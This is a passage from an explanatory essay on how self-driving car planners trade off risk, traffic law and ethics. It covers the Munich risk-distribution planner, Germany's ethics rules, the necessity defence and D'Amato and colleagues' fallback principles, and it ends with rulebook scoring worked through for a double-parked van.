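| Risk to the cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.004 |
| Risk to the robotaxi's passenger | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.001 | 2.5% × 0.2 = 0.005 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.001 | 2.5% × 0.2 = 0.005 |
| Total risk | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0040 | 0.0047 |
| Average difference, J_E | 0.0060 | 0.0007 |

The close pass has the lowest total risk, but the cyclist bears most of it. The wide pass shares the risk more evenly. The greatest possible harm is 0.5 on both paths, so J_M makes no difference here, and nobody is at fault. With equal weights, the close pass scores 0.0100 and the wide pass 0.0053. The robotaxi takes the path with the lower score, so it passes wide. It would pass close only if the weight on equality were less than an eighth of the weight on average risk. The wide pass would still score lower if it meant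 crossing a solid line, because the formula includes no penalty for the car's own breaches of the traffic code.

The equality term can favour a path that makes some people less safe without making anyone safer. Suppose a third path leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.010 and raises the other two risks tenfold, to 0.010. With equal weights, this path has the same total cost as the close pass, and any greater weight on equality would give it the lower cost. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

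The exponent γ matters just as much. If it is 1, reducing the worst possible harm from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the term by 0.1, which is far larger than any difference in the table. If it is 10, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001, which is comparable with the other terms. An engineer who adjusts γ is deciding how much weight to give a remote catastrophe relative to an everyday danger.

The planner applies traffic law through the responsibility term. It works out where each person could legally go, and anyone who would be in a collision outside their legal area counts as responsible for it. A pedestrian who crosses illegally therefore gets less weight than one who crosses on a green signal. The planner also assigns a small responsibility to motor vehicles, because of their mass, and to a driver who would hit another car from behind. Goodall had objected to software that singled out safer vehicles,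 but on this view heavy vehicles can fairly bear more risk because they create more danger on the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the discount will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. They accept that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The printed mathematics is also harsher than they intend. J_B is an average, but J_R is a plain sum, so with three road users, any r_i above one third turns extra danger to that person into a saving. Dividing J_R by n would correct this. (Their preprint also has J_B where J_R should be in the last term of the cost formula.)

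To test the planner, they ran it in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. The scenarios were set in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations written by hand. They compared the planner, with all its ethical weights equal, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they compared only the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

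Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner left the car's own risk about as high as the selfish planner did, but the risk to others was much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. This result is encouraging but partly to be expected, because the researchers judged the planner by the same risk estimates it was minimising. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent test. It broadly fitted the pattern, except that harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. They did not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

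*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that existing planners measure everyone's risk from the car's point of view, even though a pedestrian does not know what the car is about to do. In tests of a planner that could switch between viewpoints, the risk calculated from other people's viewpoints generally differed from the risk calculated from the car's. A distribution of risk that is fair by the car's calculations may therefore not be fair to the people around it. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the same principles to another kind of software, using average risk and equality as penalties for a system that learns to drive by trial and error.

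### Ethical goal functions

Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights or a maximum risk, and want a social consensus to settle both. To reach one, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) propose in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that legislators enact an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's possible actions by how well they serve what society values. The car would then take the action with the highest score, even if that meant breaking a traffic rule.

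The inputs to a decision about speed might include the risk of collision, the road, the weather, the condition of the vehicle and the behaviour of other road users. The output would be the best speed, which could be above the limit if, for example, the car had to finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. The same function could determine whether and how to mount the pavement.

Reed and colleagues chose these two cases because the Law Commission of England and Wales had asked the public about them. The 178 respondents disagreed widely. Some would never let an automated car speed, while others would allow it for five or ten seconds. Most accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Reed and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of rules for automated cars would be adequate. But people who disagree about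 when a car may mount a kerb will not easily agree on a function for it either. Reed and colleagues respond that laws need democratic legitimacy rather than unanimous support. Governments could show the public simulations of a proposed function before enacting it, and revise it afterwards if people disliked how the cars behaved.

An international body would define the general framework and each country would fill in the values, so a car might switch functions at a border. Manufacturers could still make a car feel sporty or comfortable within those limits, but owners could not change the function. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob", which would let passengers choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. They argue that the knob puts too much responsibility on users, who might cause a pedestrian's death by choosing the egoistic setting, and that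 developers would still have to define what each setting means.

Reed and colleagues explain who should decide much better than they explain what to decide, since they describe the kinds of things a goal function should consider but do not write one. For the double-parked van, a government would have to state how much risk to an oncoming driver is acceptable to save a passenger ten minutes. Speed limits already involve trade-offs of that kind, but they do not state them explicitly. Reed and colleagues report that everyone who voted in a poll at a 2021 conference agreed that safety should come before comfort and travel time. Taken literally, that priority would mean the car never leaves the driveway, as in Goodall's example.

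They also think it would be very difficult to limit the function to emergencies, because somebody would have to define an emergency in advance. But if the function ran all the time, the car would obey a traffic rule only when obeying it scored better.

### Germany's rules on unavoidable harm

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing down moral rules for driving software. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 2017 report contains twenty rules, several of which deal with harm that a car cannot avoid.

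Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars to prevent such situations. Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew of exceptions, such as hitting a tanker, which might cause an oil spill, but preferred a rule that engineers could implement and that would work in most cases.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission held that nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but may not be culpable. A court can judge this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, but a programmer has to decide without knowing them. The rule is an argument against any intuition layer that would make such decisions, because the commission thought software could not replace a responsible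 driver's moral judgement.

Rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

The parts of Rule 9 about numbers of casualties are in tension. The commission compared programming that minimises casualties to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but reduces the risk for everyone. It thought such programming could be lawful if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but if several people were already in immediate danger, it thought it reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest. The members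 could not reach full agreement and called for more research.

The German act on autonomous driving of July 2021 turned some of these rules into law. In outline, it requires an accident-avoidance system that takes in the available manoeuvres and the harm each would cause. The system must try to avoid and reduce harm, and if some harm is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. If more than one manoeuvre still remains, the act does not determine which the car should take. The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, the permission to reduce the number of injuries and the special protection for uninvolved people.

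*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), by Kriebitz, Max and former commission member Lütge, criticises these gaps. They object that the act does not define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the law. They suspect the legislature shared the commission's opposition to trading some lives for others, but they want a clear statement on whether the number of people matters. They also argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such questions.

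The Munich planner gives less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for it, as a jaywalker may be. If breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic, this discount may be illegal in Germany whenever every option endangers a life. Otherwise, manufacturers could apply it as they liked.

Under a German decree of 2022, a self-driving car may not treat the protection of people outside it as less important than that of its occupants. The European Union adopted a similar requirement in the same year. Both would rule out the selfish planner in life-threatening situations, but neither applies to the case of the double-parked van, where nobody is in danger.

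### The case against an ethics module

Some engineers and philosophers doubt that driving software needs a separate component for ethics. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a car cannot make moral decisions because its software manipulates numbers without understanding what they represent. They illustrate this with a coffee machine that chooses whom to serve and ends up serving young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but its behaviour is still discriminatory, and its designers have to prevent such behaviour.

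Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a moral machine but accept that driving software needs moral limits, and they propose their own algorithm. Each road user has a claim to safety, and designers weight each claim according to what the public finds acceptable, such as extra protection for vulnerable people. In ordinary driving, the software receives a penalty for breaking the traffic code and for getting close to someone, and the penalty for closeness is larger if that person has a stronger claim. If every available action leads to a collision, the software ignores progress and compares expected harms, using a "profile" that determines whose claim prevails.

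One profile draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst off. It first excludes actions that break the traffic code, then actions that endanger people who had no part in the situation, so the car may never use the pavement. Among the remaining actions, it minimises the largest expected harm, provided nobody else's harm passes a danger threshold. Evans and colleagues keep the traffic code in force because it is the established way to settle competing claims and because anyone hurt by a breach could fairly complain.

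Oddly, the traffic code is only one factor among several in ordinary driving but becomes absolute once a collision is certain. The car may cross a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian, but if a collision is certain, it may not cross the same line to strike another vehicle lightly instead of hitting the pedestrian hard.

Tesla's approach uses no written moral rules. According to *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems". The trolley problem is the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. His examples are milder, such as whether to drive round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He argues that a network trained on human driving also learns human values. According to the chapter list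 in *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), he was still using the trolley problem as an example in a February 2026 talk.

Training a network on human driving probably works well for puddles and might get a robotaxi past the van, but it is less convincing for emergencies. Goodall notes that a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and the network could learn to do the same. Reed and colleagues add that crashes are too rare for any training set to cover properly, and that a company may have to justify its car's behaviour in court.

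A third view, presented by Stanford HAI, is that the existing social contract of driving, which includes the duty of care, essentially solves the trolley problem.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer and one of the inventors of RSS, plays down exotic dilemmas for a different reason. He told the Wall Street Journal that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions" about self-driving cars (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*). He is probably right that most moral questions arise in ordinary driving. That is an argument against a special crash mode, but the Munich planner doesn't depend on one because it distributes risk whenever the car moves.

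### What developers have disclosed

Developers have described some of their priorities in general terms. A Waymo product director told Berk that for large animals such as moose, the company gives priority to reducing the risk of human injury. For small ones such as chipmunks and birds, he said, the software accounts for the possible danger of braking or swerving. These priorities are broadly in line with Germany's Rule 7. Berk also asks about foxes, porcupines and pets, but the article includes no answer from the company.

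Mobileye has published more than most companies, including the mathematics of RSS. Berk lists its five principles: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not seize the right of way, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The last principle applies, for example, when a pedestrian steps out and the car can swerve into an empty lane. None of the five covers a situation in which every option causes a crash. Shalev-Shwartz says the company's simulations produced no accidents when every driver followed the principles, but real cars will share the road with people who do not.

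He also says that Mobileye can adjust the software to suit the vehicle, so that a sports car drives more aggressively and a minivan puts more emphasis on safety. If that affects safety margins as well as comfort, the danger to a cyclist will depend partly on which model a stranger bought. Volvo told Berk that its automated cars would drive calmly and within the speed limit. That is a clear commitment about one traffic rule, but it leaves open how the cars would divide risk.

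None of these statements includes the numbers a planner needs. The companies do not say how much weight they give a passenger's safety relative to a pedestrian's, the highest risk they will accept to make progress, or how much less weight, if at all, they give the safety of people who break traffic rules. Tesla may not have such numbers in a form that anyone could publish.

The statements also do not settle how cars from the same fleet should treat each other. Shalev-Shwartz thinks ownership should make no difference, but Berk found no regulation that would stop a company from programming its cars to favour one another in a conflict.

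## When the law itself excuses breaking a traffic rule

Most moral rules proposed for driving software rest on the assumption that the law gives no answer or should give way. Gerdes and his co-authors at Ford and Stanford think this is seldom the case, because the wider law already excuses most breaches of the traffic code that morality would require. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether an automated car could ever ethically depart from it. He concluded that where breaking a traffic rule seems ethically reasonable, the law generally allows it too.

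If he is right, developers need no separate moral theory for emergencies. D'Amato and colleagues promise a solution "with no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Their solution depends on how much the law excuses, and courts have excused less than their paper suggests.

### The necessity defence

A driver who pleads necessity has to admit breaking the rule. Texas has the defence in its criminal code, while in some other states judges have developed it case by case. D'Amato and colleagues take their model from Florida, whose standard wording appears in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2012). Applied to a driver, it has six elements:

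1. The driver reasonably believed that there was a danger, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. The danger threatened significant harm to the driver or someone else.
3. The threatened harm was real, imminent and impending.
4. The driver had no reasonable way to avoid the danger except by committing the offence.
5. The driver committed the offence in order to avoid the danger.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

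A driver who crosses a solid line into an empty lane because a pedestrian has stepped out can meet all six conditions, since crossing the line harms no one. A driver going round the double-parked van does not meet the second. D'Amato and colleagues add that swerving into a lane the driver cannot see may count as negligent rather than necessary, because nobody could have known what harm it would cause.

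The danger need not have been real, as long as it looked so real that a "reasonably cautious and prudent person" would have seen no other way out. This helps a human who swerves to avoid what looks like a child but turns out to be a plastic bag. It is less clear whether it helps software, which may mistake a shadow for a child when no human would. The defendant must also have actually believed in the danger. An ADS has probability estimates, and a court would have to decide whether those count as a belief or whether someone at the company must have held the belief.

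In other respects the wording favours the defendant. Under the 2014 version in Law of Self Defense's *Florida Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases*, jurors should acquit if they have a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant acted out of necessity.

The cases are less encouraging. D'Amato and colleagues quote a line from the Californian case *People v. Morris*, that a citizen cannot be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code", but they don't mention that Morris lost. According to the appellate department of the California Superior Court (1987), he rode his motorcycle through Ventura so fast that a police officer doing about 70 mph fell behind. He ran a red light and a stop sign and overtook cars in the bicycle lane. He believed that his girlfriend was having a miscarriage at the house he was heading for. The court upheld his conviction for reckless driving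 because he could have telephoned for an ambulance. His defence was also weakened because he never mentioned the emergency to the officer who stopped him. The quoted line is an aside about a different situation, in which the driver or "presumably" a passenger needs a hospital.

The reasoning in *Morris* matters for robotaxis because they can always phone for help. If a passenger has a heart attack, the company can call an ambulance, so it might struggle to show that speeding was the only reasonable option.

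*Leming v. Texas* (2016), the source of the reassuring sentence about swerving prudently around a fallen branch or a stray cyclist, is an even weaker foundation, because only four of the nine judges on the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals joined the part of the opinion that contains the sentence. Those four read the Texas lane rule as making it an offence to leave a lane without good reason, even when doing so is safe. The driver, who was drunk or drugged, had been weaving along a road in Longview in his Jeep, and the court held that the police were entitled to stop him.

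In November 2022, after D'Amato and colleagues had published, the same court rejected that reading. *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin* (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 2022) describes the earlier vote as a tie and holds that a driver breaks the lane rule only by leaving the lane unsafely. If anything, the new reading gives a robotaxi more freedom to steer around a branch, but a developer who had coded the old reading would still have an out-of-date rule. Texas prosecutors now treat the elements of the offence as settled, according to TDCAA's *DWI Corner, FTMSL*, but in a separate opinion in a later case at the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024), a judge called *Hardin* "both wrong and highly problematic". Both cases concerned broken lines between lanes running the same way, so neither settles when a car may cross a double yellow line.

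D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that case law is patchy, because a state court's ruling binds only in that state and hardly any traffic offences reach an appeal. Their broader point still holds, because law outside the traffic code can require a swerve. California's civil jury instructions cite a ruling that drivers must take ordinary care to avoid a collision, by steering as well as braking if that is reasonable. Staying in the lane and hitting someone may therefore be negligent.

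### Four principles, in order

D'Amato and colleagues turn this body of law into four principles for the ADS.

Principle 0 is a strict duty of care to each road user. The car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

Principle 1 sets out for developers when the car should break a traffic rule. Breaking the rule must be necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision that the car cannot avoid within the rules. The car must also predict that obeying would cause more harm, and the manoeuvre must not breach the duty of care to anyone else. For example, the car may exceed an absolute speed limit to get clear of an oncoming vehicle if braking would not prevent the crash.

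Principle 2A requires the car to follow the code in all other situations where the code is explicit. The justification is partly legal, since there is no clear defence for breaking an unambiguous rule when nobody is in imminent danger. It is also partly democratic, because if automated cars follow the code, legislators can change how whole fleets drive by amending it, whereas human drivers may ignore the amendment.

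Principle 2B applies when a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so". The car should then choose manoeuvres that help it or other road users keep moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable. This principle lets a robotaxi pass the double-parked van in states whose traffic codes have an exception for obstructions.

The principles are narrower than the necessity defence. Principle 1 concerns only collisions, so a robotaxi with a bleeding passenger must keep to the speed limit, even though the aside in *Morris* suggests that a court might excuse a human driver for speeding. Dutch law also allows more than the principles do. Prakken notes that a driver there may safely go through a red light if necessary to get an injured person to hospital in time, under a general principle that people may break a criminal provision to protect a legitimate interest.

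### Three envelopes and a fallback order

To make the principles usable by a motion planner, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car, one inside another.

- The ride comfort envelope is the outermost. If someone enters it, the car may have to brake or steer in a way passengers would notice. A manufacturer can set it to suit the driving style of its brand.
- The duty of care envelope is the smallest distance from another road user or object that still counts as taking reasonable care. It depends on how well the car can manoeuvre in the conditions, what others can reasonably expect, and the traffic code.
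- The collision envelope is the car's own outline, plus a buffer for uncertainty in the sensors.

The envelopes can grow with speed or on a slippery road, and can differ for pedestrians and vehicles. According to the paper, the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires, because its inventors designed it to guarantee that no collision occurs.

Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision. If another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap but no collision is imminent, the car must restore the gap within a reasonable time while obeying the code. In ordinary traffic, the planner first looks for a path that respects all three envelopes and the code, giving up comfort if necessary.

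When the planner predicts a collision, for example with a pedestrian, it goes through the following list in order and takes the first kind of path it can find.

| Order | Collision with the pedestrian | Duty of care distance from the pedestrian | Duty of care distance from everyone else | Traffic code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoided | Kept | Kept | Obeyed |
| 2 | Avoided | Given up | Kept | Obeyed |
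| 3 | Avoided | Given up | Kept | Broken, if the car can comply again or reach a safe state by the end |
| 4 | Lessened by braking and steering as hard as possible | Given up | Kept | Not specified, but the car must end in a safe state |

The column for everyone else is the same in every row. The planner will sacrifice comfort and the pedestrian's margin, and break the traffic code, before it makes a third party worse off.

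The condition about the end of the path is needed because the planner plans only about ten seconds ahead. Without it, the car might swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid one crash and then have no way back just after those ten seconds end. If the sensors fail partway through, the software should treat the predicted collision as still coming.

### A pedestrian steps out

In the paper's worked example, a car is on a two-lane road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian steps into its path. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), and the pedestrian is 28 metres ahead. The car covers 6 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to respond, which leaves 22 metres for braking. At 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 7 m/s (15 mph).

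If it steers instead, it covers those 22 metres in 1.1 seconds. Accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², it can move about 3 metres across in that time, which is enough to cross the line and miss her.

Suppose first that the oncoming lane is empty. No lawful path avoids the collision, so the first two rows of the table are unavailable. The planner takes the path over the line, which avoids the collision, brings nobody else within the duty of care envelope, and lets the car return to its own lane afterwards. A good driver would surely do the same, and the necessity defence would very probably cover it.

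If there is a car in the oncoming lane, crossing the line would bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, which rules out the third row as well. The planner brakes as hard as it can and steers within its lane if that helps, but the car still hits the pedestrian.

Few people would object to the principle when the alternative is a head-on crash at a combined 40 m/s. But it also forbids entering the duty of care envelope, which is larger than the collision envelope and can be entered without causing a collision. Taken literally, the principle requires the car to hit the pedestrian rather than pass uncomfortably close to another driver without touching him. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that an overly cautious envelope can take away the car's chance of avoiding a collision. An engineer who adds half a metre to the envelope for safety could remove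 the only path that would save a pedestrian.

### Excuses after the event, software before it

Courts apply the necessity defence to past actions, but Prakken points out that an automated car must judge whether its next action is legal. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) makes the related point that drivers weigh up the risk of a fine while on the road. An automated car has no such driver, so its developers must set its general rules on traffic violations when they build it.

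Some excuses are harder to claim for decisions made in advance. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes a hypothetical driver of a full school bus who runs over a pedestrian on the pavement to avoid a collision that would kill everyone aboard. German law does not justify this, but it may excuse the driver because it is so hard to sacrifice oneself. In practice, most drivers in this position react by reflex, and prosecutors are unlikely to charge them unless their own negligence led to the emergency. An engineer who programs the same choice, by contrast, is in no danger and has months to think about it.

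A company may also find it harder than a human driver to meet the requirement that there was no reasonable alternative. The driver can say that there was nothing else to do in the last second, but a prosecutor could ask the company why it had not programmed its fleet to pass parked vans more slowly.

Software keeps better records than a human driver. Manas and colleagues describe a car that logs an illegal manoeuvre as legally permissible under an emergency exception, and Prakken thinks a log of the system's internal actions may be enough to explain its behaviour in court. Such a log would be better evidence of what was on the road than a shaken driver's memory. However, the label "permissible" is only the system's own classification of the manoeuvre and does not prove that the exception applied.

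The defence can also fail if the car helped cause the danger. Suppose a robotaxi passes a row of parked vans a little too fast, a pedestrian walks out between two of them, and the robotaxi has to cross the line to miss her. In Florida the company could still plead necessity, because nobody caused the danger intentionally. California's stricter test, as quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*, requires that the defendant "did not substantially contribute to the emergency". Excessive speed might well count as a substantial contribution.

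D'Amato and colleagues accept that a car at fault may lose the defence, and say it should avoid the injury anyway. That is plainly the right instruction, but it is an exception to their thesis, because the law could convict the company for a manoeuvre that morality required. If the car had been speeding, one could fairly reply that the speeding was the real wrong, but the charge might still be for crossing the line.

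### A scrape or a death

Under Florida's instruction, jurors weigh the harm the driver avoided against the harm the driver caused. D'Amato and colleagues simplify this test by interpreting harm as "a collision independent of severity", so the car only has to predict whether there will be a collision, not how badly anyone would be hurt. Engineers then don't have to predict injuries, which they cannot do reliably, or put a value on different people. However, the car is also not allowed to scrape one vehicle to avoid killing someone.

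If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is full, a self-driving car might be able to avoid her only by steering into an empty parked car. The paper is inconsistent about whether it is allowed to do so. Principle 0 protects "road users", which presumably excludes an empty car. The definition of the duty of care envelope also covers objects, as does the rule for a hazard that will not lead to a collision. The steps for an imminent collision, which apply here, mention only "actors" and "road users", so on that wording alone the car could hit the parked one. But the conclusion states that the car "will not intentionally create another collision to resolve the first", with no exception for empty vehicles.

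D'Amato and colleagues probably intended this conclusion, in which case the car hits the pedestrian. Germany's ethics commission would have it hit the parked car instead, since the commission's Rule 7 accepts damage to property to prevent injury to a person. A human driver who chose the parked car would also have a good case under Florida's six elements. The principles are therefore stricter than the law from which they are derived. D'Amato and colleagues have added a moral rule against causing a small collision to avoid a large one, and amending it to exempt unoccupied property would not be difficult.

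### The social contract and its critics

D'Amato and colleagues defend the ban by treating driving as a social contract. Legislators and judges have worked out what drivers owe one another, and a driver who meets those duties has done what ethics requires. Neither the traffic code nor appeal rulings oblige anyone to minimise the total harm of a crash. They also cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded in an early paper on the trolley problem that violating somebody's rights to produce a better outcome is wrong.

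Gerdes gives a more intuitive version. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid him, but it should not involve an oncoming driver who was obeying the rules. People who keep their side of the contract then have nothing to fear from automated cars. He adds that nobody can calculate in an instant how badly each person would be hurt, and that a company whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

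A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, has several answers. Minimising harm is not wrong just because the law doesn't require it. The existing contract was also written for human drivers, who have no time to compare outcomes, and that is a poor reason to restrict software that has the time. Most people both drive and walk, so if they renegotiated the contract, they would have good reason to accept more damage to cars in return for fewer deaths. Uncertainty is a serious objection to fine calculations about who would be hurt more, but choosing to wreck an empty car rather than kill a pedestrian doesn't require a precise forecast.

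Gerdes's appeal to who created the conflict has another weakness. In the paper, the "imminent hazard" is the person the car is about to hit, and the planner gives up that person's safety margin. The definition includes hazards that arise because the car failed to keep its distance, so a woman on a crossing whom the car detected too late counts as the hazard. Everyone else's margin then takes priority over hers, although she broke no contract. Their margins would also take priority over that of a six-year-old who stepped out carelessly.

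The utilitarian case is much weaker when the third party would be badly hurt. An oncoming driver in his own lane has a strong claim not to be hit head-on because of a stranger's mistake, and a car that might do this would be hard to trust. The principles therefore seem right about the head-on collision, even though they seem wrong about the scrape.

Legal doctrine has not proved neutral between these positions either. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) looks to Anglo-American necessity cases for guidance on unavoidable accidents. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* objects that his answer rests on moral principles that utilitarians have reason to reject. It reads the doctrine differently and offers a partial answer that both utilitarians and their opponents could accept. Pareto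 efficiency, the idea in its title, concerns whether a change can help someone without making anyone worse off. Crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid the pedestrian does this, which may be why nobody disputes that case.

### How nearly law and ethics coincide

Prakken reaches a conclusion close to Gerdes's by a different argument. He argues that the legal and ethical requirements for automated vehicles "almost completely coincide", because traffic ethics derives from the values that traffic law exists to promote, namely safe and efficient traffic. A good ethical reason to break a rule will often fall under a general legal exception, and if no written exception fits, courts can apply unwritten principles. He would rather researchers worked on careful, anticipatory driving than on algorithms for moral dilemmas.

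Prakken's account of Dutch law also shows how much the social contract depends on the country. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, even without negligence, unless the accident was due to force majeure (circumstances beyond the driver's control). Courts seldom accept that excuse. Drivers should expect cyclists without lights and pedestrians who suddenly cross, and when the victim is a child under 14, the excuse almost never succeeds. The reasoning is that people who choose to drive dangerous machines should bear the risk. Prakken infers that a car should avoid such collisions at all reasonable cost. D'Amato and colleagues also want the car to do everything it can to avoid them, but they start from the premise that a person who steps out has broken a duty to the car.

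Of the Dutch cases Prakken mentions, the closest to a trolley problem involved a driver who swerved into the left lane at night to avoid a roe deer that had run out of a forest, and crashed into another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that he could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. If the other car was visible, the principles of D'Amato and colleagues would have required an automated car to stay in its lane and hit the deer. The court was being lenient towards a frightened man, and it is hard to see why the same leniency should apply to planning software.

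Of the five forms of the gap, the whole-law argument succeeds most clearly where the code forbids what morality requires, at least when a collision is imminent, the way out is clear and the car did not cause the danger. Emergencies that build up more slowly are harder for it to resolve. *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law* argues that the requirement of imminence makes criminals of some people whose actions are morally justified. It also describes a homeless family who, after trying every lawful way to find shelter, take refuge in an empty building in midwinter and burn some furniture to keep warm. English law gives them no defence. The robotaxi with a bleeding passenger may be in a similar position.

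The four principles cover unavoidable crashes that the code does not address, though not in every case. If two pedestrians step out from opposite sides and the car can avoid only one, both are imminent hazards, and the fallback order does not determine which one the car should hit.

The whole-law argument is less helpful when rules are vague. Principle 2B requires the car to keep moving unless the risk is "unreasonable", and somebody still has to decide which risks are unreasonable when the oncoming lane is half hidden.

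Legal excuses for breaking a traffic rule help least when the traffic code permits something immoral. For example, the duty of care sets a minimum distance from pedestrians, so a car complies even if it gives pedestrians in rich districts more than the minimum and those in poor districts exactly the minimum. Prakken's two values, safety and efficiency, do not help either, because such a car could satisfy both on average while treating people unfairly.

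For rules that are clear but widely ignored, the argument widens the gap between the software and human drivers. Prakken himself counts slight speeding in a queue of cars as illegal but socially acceptable. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that an automated car has no legal basis to speed just because humans do.

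## Ranking legal and moral rules so the car knows which to break first

D'Amato and colleagues' ranking of fallback options for when a pedestrian steps out covers only one kind of emergency. A rulebook extends the idea to all of a car's rules, whether they come from the traffic code, ethics or passenger comfort. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) at nuTonomy, which used it to specify how its self-driving cars should behave.

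### How a rulebook compares two paths

In a rulebook, a rule is a formula that takes a possible path and what other road users do in the meantime, and returns a violation score. Zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse breach.

The scores have to measure how badly a rule is broken, because the method assumes that the car will sometimes break rules. Suppose a 45 km/h speed limit scored 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach. Once a car had exceeded the limit, slowing down would not improve its score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes.

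The rules also need an order of priority. Censi and colleagues use a preorder, a kind of ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists the ways in which two rules can then relate:

- One rule can have strict priority over the other. No improvement on the lower rule, however large, makes up for a worse breach of the higher one.
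- The rules can have equal rank. Developers may then merge them into a single score, such as a weighted sum.
- The rules can be incomparable, which means that nobody has decided which matters more. If one path does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the rulebook may not choose between them.

Write r(x) for the violation score of path x on rule r. Path x is at least as good as path y if the following holds:

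For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ that outranks r and has r′(x) < r′(y).

Whenever path x breaks a rule worse than path y does, x must make up for it by breaking a more important rule less. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the car compares the paths on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that an ordinary weighted cost function is another special case, in which all rules have equal rank.

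### The double-parked van in numbers

In a variation on the earlier example, the robotaxi is behind the double-parked van and a cyclist has stopped beside the van to wait for its driver. The robotaxi can pass without touching the solid line, but only 0.4 metres from the cyclist. If it crosses the line, it can leave her the 1.5 metres that its clearance rule requires. We assume for now that the opposite lane is visibly empty. The numbers are invented.

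| | Clearance: metres short of 1.5 | Solid line: seconds spent over it | Progress: seconds of delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

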